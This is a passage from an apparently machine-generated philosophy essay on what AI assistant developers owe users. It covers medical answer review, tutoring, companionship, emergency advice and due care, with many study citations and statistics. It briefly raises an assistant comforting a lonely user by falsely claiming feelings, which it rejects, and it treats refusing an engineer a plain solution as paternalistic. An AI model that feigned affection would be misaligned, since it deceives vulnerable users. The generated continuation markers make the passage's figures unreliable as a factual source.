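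Ten minutes is a guess, but review does take time. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), actors playing patients described their symptoms to an AI system, which took a medical history and left the diagnosis for a doctor to approve. The doctors needed about 60% of the time that a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. The system's questions covered 64.2% of the important warning symptoms, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for two groups of human clinicians. But the doctors thought that, on average, 40% of the sections in the notes needed changes that probably mattered clinically, so review may be worth the time even when the assistant does well.

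The smaller number depends on the assistant being able to tell which questions are urgent. Suppose 1% of the questions, or 100,000 a week, are urgent. In the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases, the lowest rate of any model given the short instruction, and wrongly called 16.5% of the other cases urgent. At those rates, the filter would miss 9,800 urgent questions a week and flag about 1.6 million that weren't urgent.

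| Answers that clinicians review | Number a week | Hours a week | Full-time clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 million | 1,667,000 | 41,700 |
| Those flagged at GPT-5.5's error rates | 1.72 million | 287,000 | 7,200 |
| The 2% that look urgent | 200,000 | 33,000 | 830 |

The middle row may be too pessimistic. The test was about deciding what care a patient needs, while many real questions are about diet or the meaning of a laboratory result, which a filter could often recognise as not urgent. But real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly than symptoms were described in the test, which would make urgent questions harder to spot. The number of clinicians needed for review depends heavily on how good the filter is. Improving the filter from the middle row's level to the last row's would free more than 6,000 clinicians, so a developer has a strong reason to improve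 it before concluding that review requires too many.

### Giving the answer or teaching

When a pupil asks an assistant to solve an equation, it can give the solution or help her find it. The experiment with Turkish pupils showed that getting solutions on demand can make pupils do worse in a later exam. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found something similar. People practised fractions with ChatGPT, which they could ask for hints, answers or whole solutions, but had to do some problems without it. On those problems, people who had received this help gave up more easily and did worse.

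Evidence on AI tutoring is mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial in which 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering. Those who used an assistant within a structured method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test without AI than those who had only lecture slides, a large gain. Those who used it without guidance did about as well as those with slides. In another trial in the same review, neither guided nor unrestricted help made a detectable difference to exam scores. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) concludes that such experiments don't support a general claim that AI tutoring either improves or undermines learning.

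So an assistant can't owe pupils better exam results. At most, it should offer help that is likely to teach them something when they want to learn. The pupil bears most of the burden of this kind of help. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people whose tutor led them to the answer through questions spent 13.3 minutes on a practice session, compared with 6.8 minutes for people who simply got the correct answer. For a pupil with six sessions a week, that is about 39 extra minutes.

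That is a real burden, but perhaps lighter than it looks. People whose tutor asked questions reported finding the practice less burdensome than those who received explanations, even though they spent nearly twice as long on it. The difference was greatest for people who knew least at the start. A developer therefore can't assume that pupils will hate being taught through questions.

It is harder for an assistant than for a teacher to know who wants teaching. A teacher who knows her class may refuse to give out the answers, since even an unwilling pupil may benefit from being taught. An assistant that receives an equation with no explanation doesn't know whether it comes from a child with homework or an engineer in a hurry, and refusing to give the engineer the solution would be paternalistic. The assistant can offer both the solution and teaching, for instance by asking whether the user would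 like to work through the problem.

Schools are better placed to decide. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes assistants that teachers set up for their own courses. One let students lead and withheld the final answer, another explained errors in computer code without writing any code that counted towards a grade, and a third released the answers to a practice exam one at a time. Students who enrol in a course have agreed to some direction, so withholding an answer from them doesn't override their choice as it would the engineer's. A developer should at least offer schools such settings, which takes little effort, and follow the ones a school chooses.

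### Friendship from a machine

A duty would clearly spoil romantic love, but it is less clear that one would spoil friendship. Friends have a special concern for each other's welfare, and someone who becomes your friend only because a rule requires it doesn't seem to have that concern. But friends have duties to each other. If your oldest friend is in hospital, you ought to visit her, and that duty doesn't make the visit worth less to her. And if Tasioulas is right about forced marriages, the concern can grow in a relationship that the people in it didn't choose.

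Probably nobody can have a duty to become your friend, though people who already are your friends can have duties because of the friendship. A lonely man therefore has no right to have any particular person befriend him, or to have an assistant do so, even if it could.

Present assistants almost certainly can't have a relationship of mutual care with a user. If the assistant has no interests, it has no welfare for the user to care about, though he might worry about it as people sometimes worry about characters in novels. An assistant that treats millions of people with the same warmth also has little special concern for him.

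A future system might come closer to caring about the man. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss accounts on which having a desire is mainly being disposed to act in certain ways, which wouldn't require feelings. On such an account, a system that reliably acted for the man's good might count as caring about him. But if a company had built it to care about whoever paid for a subscription, it would be rather like someone under Puck's potion, who loves a person somebody else picked. Human affection also has causes that nobody chose, such as upbringing, but your upbringing didn't pick out your friends in advance, and your friends can leave you.

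Patient conversation, a joke, or help with writing to his brother can still do the man good even if the assistant offers them out of duty, just as a nurse's work can. Anderson and Anderson think that ethical robots shouldn't have emotions but must recognise people's feelings and respond to them properly. They also worry that robots might mislead people, such as the very young and the elderly, into believing the robots have feelings for them. An assistant that told the man it had missed him would comfort him by deceiving him about the thing he most wants. Avoiding this is almost no burden, so a duty of honesty here passes both steps.

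The lack of burden on the assistant also creates a problem. A human friend eventually gets tired and goes home, which ends the evening for both of them. An assistant can talk until dawn, so only the man ends up tired. The assistant should sometimes prompt him to stop, as a friend's tiredness would, for example by pointing out that it is three o'clock and he has work in the morning. On an ordinary night he can choose to go on anyway, but it would be different if he had asked the assistant last week to help him stop at midnight.

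### When a developer says that it can't

For Capriati, a limit that a developer can change doesn't cancel its duty. Suppose the company in the clinician example says that it can't review the 2% of answers that look urgent because it has only 50 clinicians. They can indeed review only 12,000 of those 200,000 answers in a week. But the company decided how many clinicians to hire, so it still has a duty to review the answers and has to hire more people or improve its filter.

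Some actors can change limits that others can't. Doctronic couldn't have changed Utah's law, but the state could, and it gave the company what it calls a "temporary custom regulated environment" for one to three years. A developer in a state without such a programme can honestly say that it isn't allowed to renew prescriptions, but it can still help a patient reach someone who is.

A developer doesn't have to remove every limit that it could remove. A rich country could train 41,700 more clinicians over the next decade and have them review every answer, but they would almost certainly do more good by treating patients. Reviewing every answer is therefore possible but not required, because it would take too much away from other people's health care. The company with 50 clinicians can't use this reason to leave urgent answers unreviewed, because reviewing them would take 830 clinicians, a small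 part of any large country's medical workforce, and would protect people in serious danger.

Until it has hired them, the company should use the 12,000 reviews for the most dangerous cases and tell everyone else that no clinician has seen their answer. It can also stop offering health advice. A company always has that option, so it can't defend a dangerous product just by saying it couldn't make it safe. But withdrawing the advice would also hurt people, including those in the region with one nurse, who may have nobody else to ask. The company should withdraw the advice if it does more harm than good, and otherwise keep offering it while it fixes the problem.

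Other limits come from businesses that build on a developer's model. Suppose a supermarket sets up an assistant to discuss only recipes, and a customer types that her chest hurts and her arm has gone numb. The supermarket may reasonably decide not to run a medical service. But if the assistant replies that it can only talk about food, the supermarket's restriction endangers her. Telling her to call an ambulance takes one sentence and no more medical skill than most adults have. A developer can prevent businesses from blocking this kind of emergency advice.

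Some failures are clearly within a company's power to fix. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a health feature that OpenAI had launched in January. They described patients with suicidal thoughts and recorded whether the software displayed a notice with a crisis line, which it did for only 4 of 14 descriptions. In one case, the notice appeared in all 16 tests when the patient reported only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the description included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on how much danger the person is in. OpenAI designed the notice and the rules for displaying it, so it couldn't say that a reliable notice was beyond its power without first trying to repair this one.

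### A right answer or a careful one?

Nobody knows how to train an assistant that never makes a mistake, so a right to a correct answer fails at step 2. An assistant may be able to answer any particular person correctly, but it can't do so for everyone.

People can't always judge correctly either. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared how nurses and two AI models judged the urgency of children's cases, using doctors' judgements as the standard. The nurses agreed with the doctors in 53.1% of cases, the older model GPT-4o in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. If patients had a right to a correct judgement every time, the hospital would violate it for nearly half the children it saw. A nurse owes each child due care, which means the attention and skill that one can reasonably expect of a nurse. It seems right to expect due care from an assistant too, though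 perhaps to a higher standard.

To say what due care requires, we need to know how often assistants fail, and the figures vary widely. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the ChatGPT feature underestimated 52% of the emergencies in their test, but this figure comes from 64 responses to four case descriptions, all of them about an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a further test of classic emergencies such as stroke, the feature underestimated none of 128.

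*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* repeated part of this test on six other models with the same four descriptions. The models underestimated 17% of the emergencies when they had to pick a letter, as in the original format, and 50% when they could answer in their own words. Every free-text answer scored as an underestimate advised the person to get care the same day, which the scoring placed one level below going to the emergency department at once. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to go to the emergency department depended on something the model asked the person to check. So the 52% probably overstates how often people would get dangerous advice, though same-day care may be too late for a person having a severe asthma attack.

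*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports that these tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of cases and that no study attributed a serious injury to them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few studies can easily miss rare injuries.

Even the lower error rates affect many people. If 100,000 urgent questions arrive each week and the assistant misses 5.5% of them, as the chatbots did with psychiatric emergencies, then 5,500 people a week get advice that isn't urgent enough. The company doesn't know who they will be, but it knows there will be thousands. One might conclude that it isn't taking due care if it keeps answering.

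That seems too quick, because a large hospital system also knows that its doctors will miss some cases next year. We have to ask what these people would have done without the assistant, whether they know how far to trust it, and whether the company could cheaply reduce the number of missed cases. The company differs most from the hospital on the last question, because a hospital has to retrain its doctors one at a time, whereas a developer can correct a fault for everyone at once. Suppose a correction costs $1 million and prevents 500 missed cases a week. Over a year that is about $38 per case, and a company that refused to pay it would not be taking due care. An error rate that we would forgive in a tired nurse may therefore be inexcusable in an assistant.

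Due care also includes warning people honestly. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people can't learn when to rely on a system whose safeguards work unpredictably. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information. That advice is useful to someone reading a laboratory report at leisure, but not much help to someone who is struggling to breathe when the assistant has told her to see a doctor tomorrow.

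A developer can come close to guaranteeing that some duties are met. Showing an emergency number in every conversation about health takes no judgement, so ordinary software can do it almost without fail. If a developer can't make an assistant reliable enough to hold private records, it can still keep the assistant from disclosing Ruth's medical records by never giving it access to them. Developers have no similar way to guarantee good advice.

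If the woman's rash was a sign of meningitis and the assistant missed it, whether she has a complaint against the company depends on what the company did beforehand. If it had tested the assistant on such cases, corrected the faults it found and trained it to ask about fever, then perhaps nobody has wronged her, although she has suffered a terrible loss and it may still be fair for the company to compensate her. If the company had known for months that the assistant failed to ask about fever, and had delayed fixing this to release a new voice for it, she has a complaint.
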